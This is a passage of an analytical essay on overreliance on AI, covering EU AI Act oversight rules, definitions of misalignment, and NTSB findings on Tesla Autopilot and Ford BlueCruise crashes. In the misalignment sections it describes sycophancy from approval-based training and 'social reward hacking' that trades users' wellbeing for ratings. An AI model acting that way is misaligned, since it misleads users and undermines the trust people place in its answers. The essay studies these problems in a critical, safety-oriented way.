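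Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and, among other things, override their output. Providers must also enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this makes awareness the remedy for a problem that design and working conditions help to cause. A provider could meet the awareness requirement with a training slide about automation bias while its interface makes agreeing with the machine the easiest option. The general duty of effective oversight might rule this out, but that duty would be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier note that for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased person would have decided, which makes automation bias difficult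 to prove.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by certain EU product laws. They will not apply directly to AI in products covered by another set of EU laws, including those on motor vehicles. In Europe, a Tesla driver's claim is therefore more likely to depend on the liability directive than on the AI Act.

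The same regulation takes the argument from foreseeable misuse further in one area, by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to do this and systems that foreseeably do it because the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Someone who asks for such an image is deliberately misusing the system, not over-relying on it. If providers have to guard against deliberate misuse, it is harder to justify ignoring users who merely trust the system too much.

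### Hindsight and the stopping point

One objection is that almost any misuse looks foreseeable afterwards. Once a driver has crashed while feeling around for a dropped phone, it is easy to say that the carmaker should have expected it. Juries already know that the accident happened, and people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome.

The best protection is to ask what the maker had on record before the harm. In *Martinez*, trade groups to which Goodrich's predecessor companies belonged had discussed mismatched tyres in 1972. One of those predecessors had planned a test in 1976 to produce evidence "for use in lawsuits involving broken beads", the bead being the part of the tyre that grips the rim. The maker of a new product has less evidence of this kind, so the objection is much stronger in the product's first year on sale than in its fifth. NHTSA considers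 that the duty to identify and reduce risks continues after a vehicle is on the road, which seems fair for cars whose makers can collect driving data and change the software remotely.

Whether a misuse was foreseeable also depends on how it is described. It was obviously foreseeable that drivers would get distracted, but not that a driver would drop his phone, reach for it with his foot on the accelerator and run this stop sign. Lawyers for each side will prefer the description that suits them. A sensible approach is to include only the details that affect whether the proposed safeguard would have worked. If the safeguard is a camera that checks where a driver is looking, it doesn't matter what he dropped, but his foot on the accelerator matters if it would have overridden the safeguard.

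Another objection is that the duty has no clear stopping point. A carmaker that has to guard against phone use might also have to guard against drunkenness, or against an owner who puts tape over the camera. Foreseeability sets only a weak limit. Under the New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025), a supplier is not liable for harm from misuse it could not reasonably foresee, but a carmaker can foresee both drunk drivers and taped-over cameras.

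Even when designers can foresee a misuse, each extra safeguard has to prevent enough further harm to justify its price and inconvenience. A camera that detects when tape is blocking it might pass this test, while a breath test before every journey might not, at least for sober drivers who would have to take it thousands of times.

This limits the duty in principle, but a maker may not know where the limit is until a jury decides. Companies can reasonably complain about being told, years later, that they should have spent another $100 per car. Detailed standards would help, but they are harder to write than they seem. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late.

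## Whether a system that invites overreliance is misaligned

A designer can be at fault for leaving out a safeguard that was easy to add, even if the system is not misaligned. Whether overreliance counts as misalignment still matters, because AI companies organise much of their safety research around alignment. If it does count, the people who train and test models have to deal with it. Otherwise they can more easily leave it to whoever designs the product around the model, or to the user.

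On a narrow view, a system is misaligned only if it is trying to do something other than what people want, so overreliance is a matter of safety or misuse. On a broad view, a system is misaligned if it is safe only with an attentive supervisor and doesn't have one. On a middle view, the answer depends on where the reliance came from, and a system is misaligned if its training made people trust it more than it deserves.

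### What the system is trying to do

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, proposed the best-known narrow definition of alignment in 2018. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called it "intent alignment" and said a system has it if "it's trying to do what we want it to do". His stereotypical bad case is an AI that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

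An aligned system in this sense can still be bad at its job. An assistant who mishears her employer and books the wrong train is still trying to do what he wants. Likewise, a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose to a patient while trying to help is unreliable but aligned. Teaching it more medicine would make it more useful without making it more aligned.

The main reason for defining alignment so narrowly is that bad aims and poor abilities need different remedies. Greater capability may make a system with bad aims more dangerous, but it should usually improve a system that has good aims and makes mistakes. Someone can accept the narrow definition and still think that overreliance kills people and that carmakers should spend heavily on preventing it.

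The definition is hard to apply to a lane-keeping function, which steers between painted lines and has no representation of what the driver wants. It would be odd to describe the function as trying to do what the driver wants, or as trying to do something else. The narrow view therefore implies that the question of misalignment hardly arises for most driver assistance, rather than that these systems are aligned.

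Whether such a system is misaligned also depends on whose wishes count. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe an aligned system, in the narrow technical sense, as one that tries to do what its "designers/users" want, but designers and users can want different things. A carmaker wants the driver to watch the road, while the driver may want to answer a message. If the car switches off its steering assistance when he picks up his phone, it does what the maker wants and, for the moment, frustrates the driver. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are concerned with hypothetical future AI that far surpasses people, and argue that many techniques for making it do what people want would also make it more useful to malicious people. Similarly, a system that does whatever its user wants at the moment may be very easy to over-rely on.

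### Scoring the machine with its real user

A simple model of the joint system of user and machine shows why some people want a broader definition. When a person checks an AI's work, the final result is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the person misses it, as *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) sets out. Suppose *p* is the chance that a driving system fails on a trip, *q* is the share of failures that drivers catch, and every failure they miss causes one harm. Then:

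harms = trips × *p* × (1 − *q*)

In an invented example, System A fails on 1 trip in 100, and its drivers catch 95 percent of the failures. System B fails on 1 trip in 1,000, but its drivers pay less attention because it works so well, and they catch only 40 percent. An ideal driver would catch 95 percent with either system.

| Per 10,000 trips | Failures | Harms with the ideal driver | Harms with the drivers it actually gets |
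|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| System B | 10 | 0.5 | 6 |

An engineer who assumes the ideal driver will conclude that B is ten times as safe as A, but in use B is slightly more dangerous. B would match A if its drivers caught half of the failures. If a driver monitoring system raised that share to 80 percent, B would cause only 2 harms.

The example depends on B being reliable enough to make people inattentive but too unreliable to run unsupervised. Even if nobody watched the road, B could cause at most 10 harms. A system that failed on 1 trip in 2,000 could cause at most 5, so it could not cause more harms than A, however complacent its drivers became.

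Several researchers have modelled why the user's share of the work might shrink. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) considers a worker with limited time, who can put more effort into each project to make it likelier to succeed, or less effort so that she can take on more projects. If she judges the AI accurately, a better AI improves their joint results. If she overrates it, she can cut her effort so far that a better AI makes the results worse, though again only over a certain range. If she underrates it, results still improve, but more slowly.

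This suggests that accurate information about the AI would solve the problem, but *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a form of overreliance that can arise even when users know exactly how good the AI is, because thinking takes effort. In its model, a rational user accepts the AI's answer if

AI's chance of being right > her own chance of being right − (cost of effort ÷ stakes)

where the stakes are her reward for a right answer plus her penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her, a wrong one costs her 4, and working the problem out costs 0.5 in effort. The last term is then 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.1. If she would be right 95 percent of the time on her own, she will accept the answers of any AI that is right more than 85 percent of the time.

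This calculation counts only what she herself stands to gain or lose. If each wrong answer also caused a stranger a loss of 45, and she cared about that as much as her own loss, the last term would fall to 0.01 and she would insist on an AI that was right more than 94 percent of the time. The two models therefore imply different remedies. Better information can help a driver who overrates his car, but it may do little for one who knows the odds and thinks a message is worth the risk, particularly if someone else bears most of that risk.

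Paying people to check carefully also becomes harder as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate falls. For example, suppose careful checking costs a worker $1 in effort and raises the share of errors she catches from 40 to 95 percent. If the AI errs once in 100 tasks, checking raises the chance of a correct result by only 0.55 percentage points, so the bonus for a correct result must be about $182 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI errs once in 1,000 tasks, it must be about $1,818. An employer might avoid this by planting known errors and paying people to find them, but a carmaker can hardly test drivers' attention by putting obstacles on a motorway.

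*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a fairly inaccurate AI can greatly improve safety if it misses different hazards than its user does. In its example, a person spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI spots 70 percent. If their misses are independent, only 6 percent of hazards (0.2 × 0.3) escape both. But this assumes that the person keeps looking as hard as before. If the AI's help makes her so inattentive that she spots fewer than a third of the hazards, the two together will miss more than the 20 percent she missed alone.

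### A specification for a driver who does not exist

On the broad view, System B has the wrong specification. Its designers assumed a driver who catches 95 percent of failures, and such drivers are too rare for the system to be safe. Meeting that specification is little evidence that the system does what people want, since they presumably want to avoid hitting anyone.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a more careful version of this argument in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is what surrounds it (such as its instructions, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context (including who uses it, for what, and under what oversight). In their example, two clinics use the same model to answer a question about a drug interaction. At one clinic the model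 answers straight away, while at the other it must first ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies. Testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference between the deployments.

Trained coders also examined 11 widely used tests of AI models, and later five more. None of the 16 scored whether a model's answers help users check them, for example by citing evidence or signalling uncertainty. So a developer could do well on all of these tests with a model whose mistakes are very hard to notice.

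In a separate experiment, the researchers gave three leading models different instructions and had coders rate 180 transcripts. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised one model's score for such help to the maximum but made no measurable difference to another's. This supports testing the model and its surroundings together. It also shows that a product designer can't always make up for a model's weaknesses with better instructions. The coders rated the help the models offered, so their ratings may be weak evidence of whether real users would take it.

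Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about alignment should say which level it concerns: the model, its responses, its interaction with users, or the whole deployment. They don't say that every unsafe deployment is misaligned. Under their proposal, a carmaker could say its steering software passed every test, but could not infer from this that the car is aligned as sold.

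Other researchers go further and treat alignment as something people and AI achieve together. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, describe a process in which "humans and AI co-adapt". *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports that mutual adaptation made a system 23 percent more robust in unfamiliar conditions, though the people in the experiment were simulated.

The broad view could help a maker as easily as a user. If people are supposed to adapt to the machine, Tesla could say that its cars are fine and that inattentive drivers have failed to do their part. To rule out that defense, someone who holds the broad view has to say how much adaptation is fair to expect, much as someone who blames the user has to show that the conditions of use were fair.

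### Reliance that training produces

The middle view is close to a definition from Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a system misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if it lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. In their example, an AI jokes about death to someone without knowing that the person is at a funeral. They class this as a mistake rather than misalignment because the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

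Under this definition, *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, counts as misalignment. A model may learn it if the people who rate its answers during training favor the ones they agree with. The model doesn't have to plan to deceive anyone or be able to explain what it is doing. This makes the definition easier to apply than Christiano's, since researchers can look for the cause in the training without settling what the model is trying to do.

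The same kind of training could plausibly produce overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues point to evidence that human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. A model trained on their ratings may therefore learn to sound more confident than it should, and its users will then trust it too much.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to emotional ties. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. Kirk and colleagues describe "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to win short-term rewards, such as high ratings or longer conversations, in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. They suggest it may be most worrying when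 neither the system nor the user intends it, because it is then hard to spot.

People also trust systems because they are good, so someone who holds the middle view has to separate the trust that comes from a system's quality from the trust its training adds. In a hypothetical experiment, a company trains one chatbot to be accurate and another to win approval, and each answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Users accept 6 of the first chatbot's 10 wrong answers and 9 of the second's. Training for approval can explain the three additional wrong answers that users accept from the second chatbot, but the other six would need a different explanation.

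Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned when it does something its designers would not endorse. If a company deliberately trained a chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, its designers would endorse the result, so the chatbot would not be misaligned on this definition. A company could therefore make a misaligned system count as aligned by adopting worse goals. Kirk and colleagues avoid this problem by using the user's long-term wellbeing as the standard, which seems better for judging overreliance, although people often disagree about what is good for them.

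The other problem is that companies can shape trust without training the model. Suppose a company tests 50 versions of a chat window and keeps the one in which users question the answers least. This could affect users in much the same way as training for approval, but the cause would lie outside the model. Shah and colleagues say that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, so on their account this would be a problem other than misalignment. Someone who thinks the underlying fault is optimising for trust rather than accuracy could reasonably extend the middle view to the interface.

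### Measuring overreliance

The broad and middle views both depend on being able to measure overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, and counted an incident as overreliance only if three language models all agreed. They found that reported cases increased as AI spread, and that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of incidents over the past decade. The count shows that the problem isn't new, but it depends on what people choose to report. It also doesn't show whether the systems were misaligned, because it includes any case where people relied on AI without adequate checking or supervision, whatever the cause.

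Older experiments usually had people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again, so that researchers could count how often they changed their answer. This works less well for chatbots, because people often have no answer of their own before they ask, and they may accept one part of a long reply and reject another.

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest that a person has relied on a language model appropriately if they achieve the desired outcome, and has over-relied if they don't. This is practical for open-ended tasks, where nobody can mark each answer right or wrong. But it does not separate bad judgement from bad luck. A patient who sensibly followed advice that is right 99 times in 100 would count as over-relying the one time it was wrong. Careless reliance would also count as appropriate if it happened to turn out well, as when a driver reads his phone all the way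 home without crashing.

Averaging over many users would reduce the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose controlled studies with planted errors, which show how often people accept wrong answers. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI track how often people disagree with it and correct it, as well as its accuracy. Its clinical case studies include a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to contribute less of their own judgement. A hospital that tracked only the AI's accuracy could easily miss this.

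Such measurements can show whether a deployment is safe with its actual users, which matters most on the broad view. The middle view also requires a comparison between different kinds of training. On the narrow view, neither would establish whether the system is misaligned, because people can trust a system too much whatever it is trying to do.

### Four cases

The three views agree about some systems and disagree about others. In the table, each entry says whether the system is misaligned.

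| Case | Narrow view | Broad view | Middle view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lane-keeper that drivers use on the wrong roads | No, if the question arises at all | Yes, if the maker could foresee this and allowed it | No |
| The same lane-keeper with strong driver monitoring | No | Depends on how much harm remains | No |
| A chatbot with a general disclaimer | No, if it is trying to help | Yes, if too few users check its answers | Depends on why users trust it |
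| A chatbot whose training for approval makes people trust it too much | Depends on what it learned to try to do | Yes | Yes |

The broad view differs most clearly from the others on the lane-keeper. Its training probably rewarded it for following lanes accurately, and drivers use it on unsuitable roads because it is convenient and nothing stops them. On the middle view, this is a serious flaw in the product but not misalignment.

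Monitoring changes the result only on the broad view, and perhaps not by enough. Suppose System B fails on 1 trip in 100 when drivers use it on undivided roads. If drivers catch 40 percent of the failures, the other 60 per 10,000 trips cause harm. Monitoring that raises the share caught to 80 percent would cut this to 20, still four times as many as System A causes on the roads it was designed for. A location lock would be a better remedy for this kind of misuse.

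A chatbot with a disclaimer is harder to judge. A warning that it can make mistakes doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. On the broad view, alignment depends on whether enough people check the answers, so the same chatbot could be aligned in a law firm that verifies every citation and misaligned in one that doesn't. This makes more sense if alignment is a property of a deployment rather than of a model. On the middle view, someone has to find out why people trust the chatbot. If they trust it partly because its training rewarded confident answers, this case becomes the same as the last one, and the disclaimer doesn't change the diagnosis.

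The chatbot trained for approval comes closest to being misaligned on every view. If it has learned to please people rather than help them, it is misaligned even in Christiano's sense. But it might be trying to help while wrongly believing that agreement serves people best. Chatbots of these two kinds could behave the same way in most conversations, so his narrow definition is hard to apply in the one case where it might count overreliance as misalignment.

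### Whether every badly designed tool is misaligned

The obvious objection to the broad view is that it covers too much. A kettle whose handle gets too hot is safe only for people who always use a cloth, and most people don't. The kettle is badly designed, but calling it misaligned would add nothing to that criticism.

Someone who holds the broad view could restrict "misaligned" to systems that take over some of a person's judgement. This excludes the kettle and includes the lane-keeper, but it also includes an old autopilot with a confusing display, and human-factors engineers have studied more or less that problem for decades under other names. The broad view also needs a standard for how far users may fall short of ideal before the specification counts as wrong, since no real user is ideal. The natural standard is whether the designer could reasonably have prevented the harm, but that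 same test decides whether the designer is at fault. So on the broad view, calling the system misaligned adds little to saying that its designer is at fault.

On the middle view, calling a system "misaligned" is more informative, because it identifies the cause of the problem and therefore where to look for a remedy. If people trust a chatbot too much because it was trained for approval, its developer should change the training. Retraining probably won't help much with a lane-keeping system that drivers trust too much because it almost never fails, so its maker should work on monitoring and the limits on where drivers can use it.

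The broad view is still right that a company shouldn't call a product aligned because it passed tests that leave out the user. The proposal from Vishwarupe and colleagues keeps this advantage without counting every fault as misalignment. A company could say that its model is aligned but that the deployment is unsafe given the people who use it, which would make clear which of the two needs work.

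### Whether anyone owns the problem

The narrow view has the opposite weakness. If overreliance isn't misalignment, it may end up being nobody's responsibility. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts tended to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents, and so to focus on the last step before the harm, where either a person did something wrong or a system behaved in an unintended way. Overreliance is often neither, since the user may mean no harm and the system may do what its designers intended.

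Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended also looking at the structure of a situation, including the incentives of the people in it. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this kind of risk to an avalanche, and suggest it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. Carmakers could face a similar pressure over driver monitoring if buyers dislike frequent alerts and choose cars that give fewer of them.

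However, a purely structural risk would stay much the same if any single party behaved differently. Most overreliance on driver assistance doesn't fit this description, because a carmaker can improve its own monitoring whatever its rivals do. Calling the problem structural can also suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, made this point in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, noting that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another participant placed negligent harms between accident and misuse, which is probably the best place for harm caused by a maker that ignores overreliance it can foresee.

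Shah and colleagues divide the risks of AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. By their definitions, a driver who trusts a lane-keeper too much isn't misusing it, because he intends no harm, and the lane-keeper isn't misaligned. That leaves mistakes and structural risks, which they set aside. This is reasonable in a paper about harms severe enough to threaten humanity, and they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes. A carmaker with good safety engineers can hold the narrow view of misalignment and still give someone the job of preventing overreliance.

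The remedies they list for mistakes fit overreliance less well. A major one is to make the AI more capable, but in the invented example, that is how an engineer would get from System A to System B. Another is to release a system in stages, starting where the stakes are low. That could reveal the problem early, but only if the developer records both how often the system fails and how often users catch the failures.

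## What crash investigators found about foreseeable misuse

After a serious crash, investigators can sometimes reconstruct how a driver missed a driving system's failure, including where the driver was looking, but outsiders rarely learn how often drivers catch such failures. The NTSB has reported on six crashes of cars with Level 2 automation switched on, four involving Tesla's Autopilot and two involving Ford's BlueCruise. That count excludes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, which the NTSB also investigated, because Uber was paying the car's operator to watch the road. The six crashes are mainly evidence of what carmakers could foresee, because each report showed them more clearly what inattentive drivers do.

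### Four crashes on Autopilot

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across a highway in front of a 2015 Tesla. Neither the car nor its driver braked. The car went under the trailer and the driver died. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because it let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Tesla had told drivers not to use Autopilot's steering on roads with crossing traffic, such as this highway.

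On January 22, 2018, in Culver City, California, a Tesla on Autopilot was following another vehicle on a motorway. When that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine, the Tesla sped up and hit it at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB gave Autopilot's design more prominence than it had after the Williston crash. The probable cause itself included the design, which let the driver disengage from driving, along with his inattention and his use of the system against Tesla's guidance.

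The Mountain View crash came two months later. As in Culver City, the car accelerated towards the obstacle. After leaving its lane, it no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, so it sped up from 62 mph towards the driver's set speed of 75 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car out of the lane because of the system's limitations, and the driver failing to respond because of distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. It added that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness".

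The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on March 1, 2019, was much like the one in Williston. A lorry crossed a highway, a Tesla on Autopilot went under its trailer at nearly 70 mph, and the Tesla driver died. The NTSB again cited the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot, with Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. This time it also cited Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to check that carmakers set such limits.

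The last of these crashes, in Delray Beach, happened nearly three years after the first and repeated it almost exactly. By then the NTSB had also recommended a remedy, so Tesla could hardly call the crash a surprise, though it could perhaps have said that of the first. But the Delray Beach driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the impact. That is too little time for a driver to become complacent, so if he was over-relying on the system, he had probably learned to do so on earlier trips.

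### Why steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention

At the time of these crashes, Autopilot monitored driver attention by measuring torque, the slight turning force that a hand applies to the steering wheel. Torque is easy to measure, but it can be a misleading sign of attention. A driver watching the road may apply none if his hands rest lightly on the wheel, and a driver reading his phone may apply plenty with his other hand or by hanging a weight on the wheel.

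Steering-wheel torque revealed little about driver attention in the Williston and Mountain View crashes. On the Williston trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected torque for 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time, according to the NTSB's BlueCruise report. On the Mountain View trip, it detected torque about two-thirds of the time. By this measure the Mountain View driver was far more engaged, but he had a game open on his phone and, like the Williston driver, did not react before the crash that killed him.

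Even a perfect torque sensor would not have helped him, because Autopilot was so slow to act on what it measured. On a divided highway, above 45 mph and behind another vehicle, it waited three minutes without torque before showing a visual warning. The next steps were:

1. An audible warning 15 seconds later.
2. Another audible warning 10 seconds after that.
3. After 5 more seconds, a continuous chime, while the car slowed to a stop in its lane.

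A driver could therefore travel for three and a half minutes, or nearly four miles at 65 mph, before the car began to stop. Using the indicator or a scroll wheel on the steering wheel also restarted the count. In Mountain View, the car stopped detecting torque on the steering wheel about six seconds before the impact, so the next visual warning was due almost three minutes after the crash. The driver had received two visual warnings and one audible one earlier in that stretch of driving. Tesla later changed the software to give warnings sooner.

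The NTSB concluded that steering-wheel torque was "an ineffective surrogate measure of driver engagement" and called for performance standards for a better measure. Tesla's instruction to watch the road didn't make up for this weakness, because monitoring is meant to catch drivers who ignore that instruction, and the torque sensor could miss them for minutes at a time.

### Where Autopilot would switch on

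Autopilot also did little to limit its use to suitable roads. Drivers could turn it on wherever there were lane markings, at 18 mph or more with no vehicle ahead, or at any speed below 90 mph, including a standstill, behind another vehicle.

On a road without a centre divider, Autopilot held the car to 5 mph above the speed limit, while on a divided road it allowed up to 90 mph whatever the limit was. Tesla's cars could therefore identify, at least roughly, whether a road had a centre divider, one of the features required by the on-screen notice. Tesla used this information to limit speed, but not to limit where drivers could use Autopilot. The information may not have been reliable enough for that, and shutting Autopilot off by mistake in heavy traffic has its own dangers. Still, it is hard to argue that the car had no way to recognise an unsuitable road.

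Tesla's position was that the driver decides where the system is safe to use. The NTSB found that, unless Tesla added safeguards, drivers would foreseeably keep using Autopilot in conditions it wasn't designed for, and the risk of further crashes would remain. It also called NHTSA's oversight "misguided" because the agency essentially waited for problems to occur. NHTSA later investigated Autopilot for defects, which led to a recall.

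### What became of the recommendations

In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to determine whether foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, among other things, posed an unreasonable risk to safety. The NTSB was treating driver inattention as one of the normal conditions in which Autopilot had to work, so a design that was safe only when drivers paid attention could count as defective.

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It rates each response to its recommendations, and these ratings are the closest thing to a record of who acted on them.

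| Recommendation | Addressed to | Request | Latest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-41 (2017) | Six carmakers, including Tesla | Keep automation to the conditions it was designed for | Tesla's response unacceptable, as of 2020 |
| H-17-42 (2017) | Six carmakers, including Tesla | Find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged, and alert them if not | Acceptable for five and unacceptable for one, as of March 2026 |
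| H-20-3 (2020) | NHTSA | Develop standards for driver monitoring with SAE | Closed in March 2026 as acceptable, and replaced by H-26-4 |
| H-26-4 (2026) | NHTSA | Require monitoring that catches repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight | Open, awaiting a response |

In its 2026 report, the NTSB did not name the carmaker whose response to H-17-42 it rated unacceptable, but it had given Tesla that rating in 2020. The report also mentions H-17-41 without updating the rating.

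The NTSB closed H-20-3 as "acceptable," although NHTSA had done research but had not produced a standard. NHTSA told investigators that SAE had shown little interest in helping and that the agency could write a standard alone. The NTSB closed its matching recommendation to SAE because SAE did not respond. Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have systems that warn distracted drivers. This weakens the excuse that nobody knew how to write such a rule, though European regulators may have accepted more false alarms than American drivers would.

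### San Antonio, second by second

Ford did not sell Level 2 cars in 2017 and was not among the six carmakers. By 2022, its hands-free system, BlueCruise, had both safeguards the NTSB had asked those carmakers to add, an eye-tracking camera and a restriction to mapped highways. The BlueCruise crashes are therefore a test of whether such safeguards are enough.

The Ford hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph in San Antonio on the night of February 24, 2024, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes. The Ford's eye-tracking system recorded where its driver looked in the last five seconds before the crash. The distances below are calculated from his speed.

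| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Duration | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 153 ft |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 44 ft |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 175 ft |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 44 ft |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 110 ft |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 22 ft |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, split into three glances that were each too short to be much use. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57 percent of the hazards, even obvious ones. A stopped car on a quiet motorway is also a rare hazard, and a driver has to notice that it isn't moving.

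Ford's software gave an alert only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The driver in the crash looked at the screen for at most 1.6 seconds at a time in those five seconds, so he never came close to an alert, and the system classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Under this rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, seeing the road for 2.4 seconds in every minute, without ever receiving an alert.

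Each of his three looks at the screen was also shorter than two seconds, the longest glance at an in-car device that NHTSA's guidelines recommend. A designer who checked the glances one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The danger came from the glances taken together, and Ford's software did not keep a running total of them.

He had, however, received two earlier alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away for at least five seconds. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, though the first long glance must have begun slightly before that period, since the first alert came at the end of it. The later alert matters more because the Honda was then about 880 feet ahead and should have been in view. That alert got him to look up, but he was soon looking at the screen again.

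This makes it harder to say that better monitoring would have saved the Honda's driver. Another chime might have prompted only another brief glance. A rule that required a longer look would have been more likely to prevent the crash. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, now tests whether a car warns a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and restarts the count only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds. Two seconds of looking at a straight, lit road might well have been enough to notice the Honda. Applying a 2025 protocol to a 2022 Ford is a little unfair, but the idea of adding up glances away from the road was not new.

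### What Ford knew about stationary vehicles

Ford had good reason to want drivers to watch the road at high speed and at night. After the crashes, it told the NTSB that it would not expect current automatic braking systems to recognise a stationary vehicle confidently enough to brake in those conditions. Before the crashes, it had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, yet it allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, by day or night.

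At those speeds, then, an alert driver was the main protection for anyone stopped in the road ahead. The NTSB named the braking system's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio, but it did not find the failure surprising. American tests at the time used stationary targets only at speeds up to 45 mph for collision warnings and 25 mph for braking, and the Ford had done well in them. That is a reasonable defence of the brakes, but a weaker defence of the decision to rely so heavily on a driver whose attention Ford checked so loosely.

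The owner's manual gave the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting moving or stationary vehicles ahead, but elsewhere warned that darkness could reduce performance. The NTSB called this information "somewhat conflicting". A driver who read the manual carefully might have expected more from the automatic braking than Ford did.

### The phone test in Philadelphia

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. One had broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both of those drivers died. The Ford was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test several hours later that the Ford driver's blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She had also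 used cannabis, though investigators could not tell when.

The monitoring system recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the impact. But a photograph its camera took two seconds before the impact shows the lower edge of a dark object in her left hand, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators thought the object was probably a phone and wondered whether the system could have recorded looking at a phone as looking at the road.

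In November 2024 the investigators tested this in a stationary car of the same model at a Ford site in Michigan. They adjusted the seat and wheel to match the photograph and asked a man to look at a series of points while they read the system's output. When he looked at the top of the bare steering wheel, the system correctly classified his gaze as off the road. When he looked at a phone he was holding there, upright or sideways, it recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sat on the steering column, facing him, and could follow the direction of his eyes but not see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

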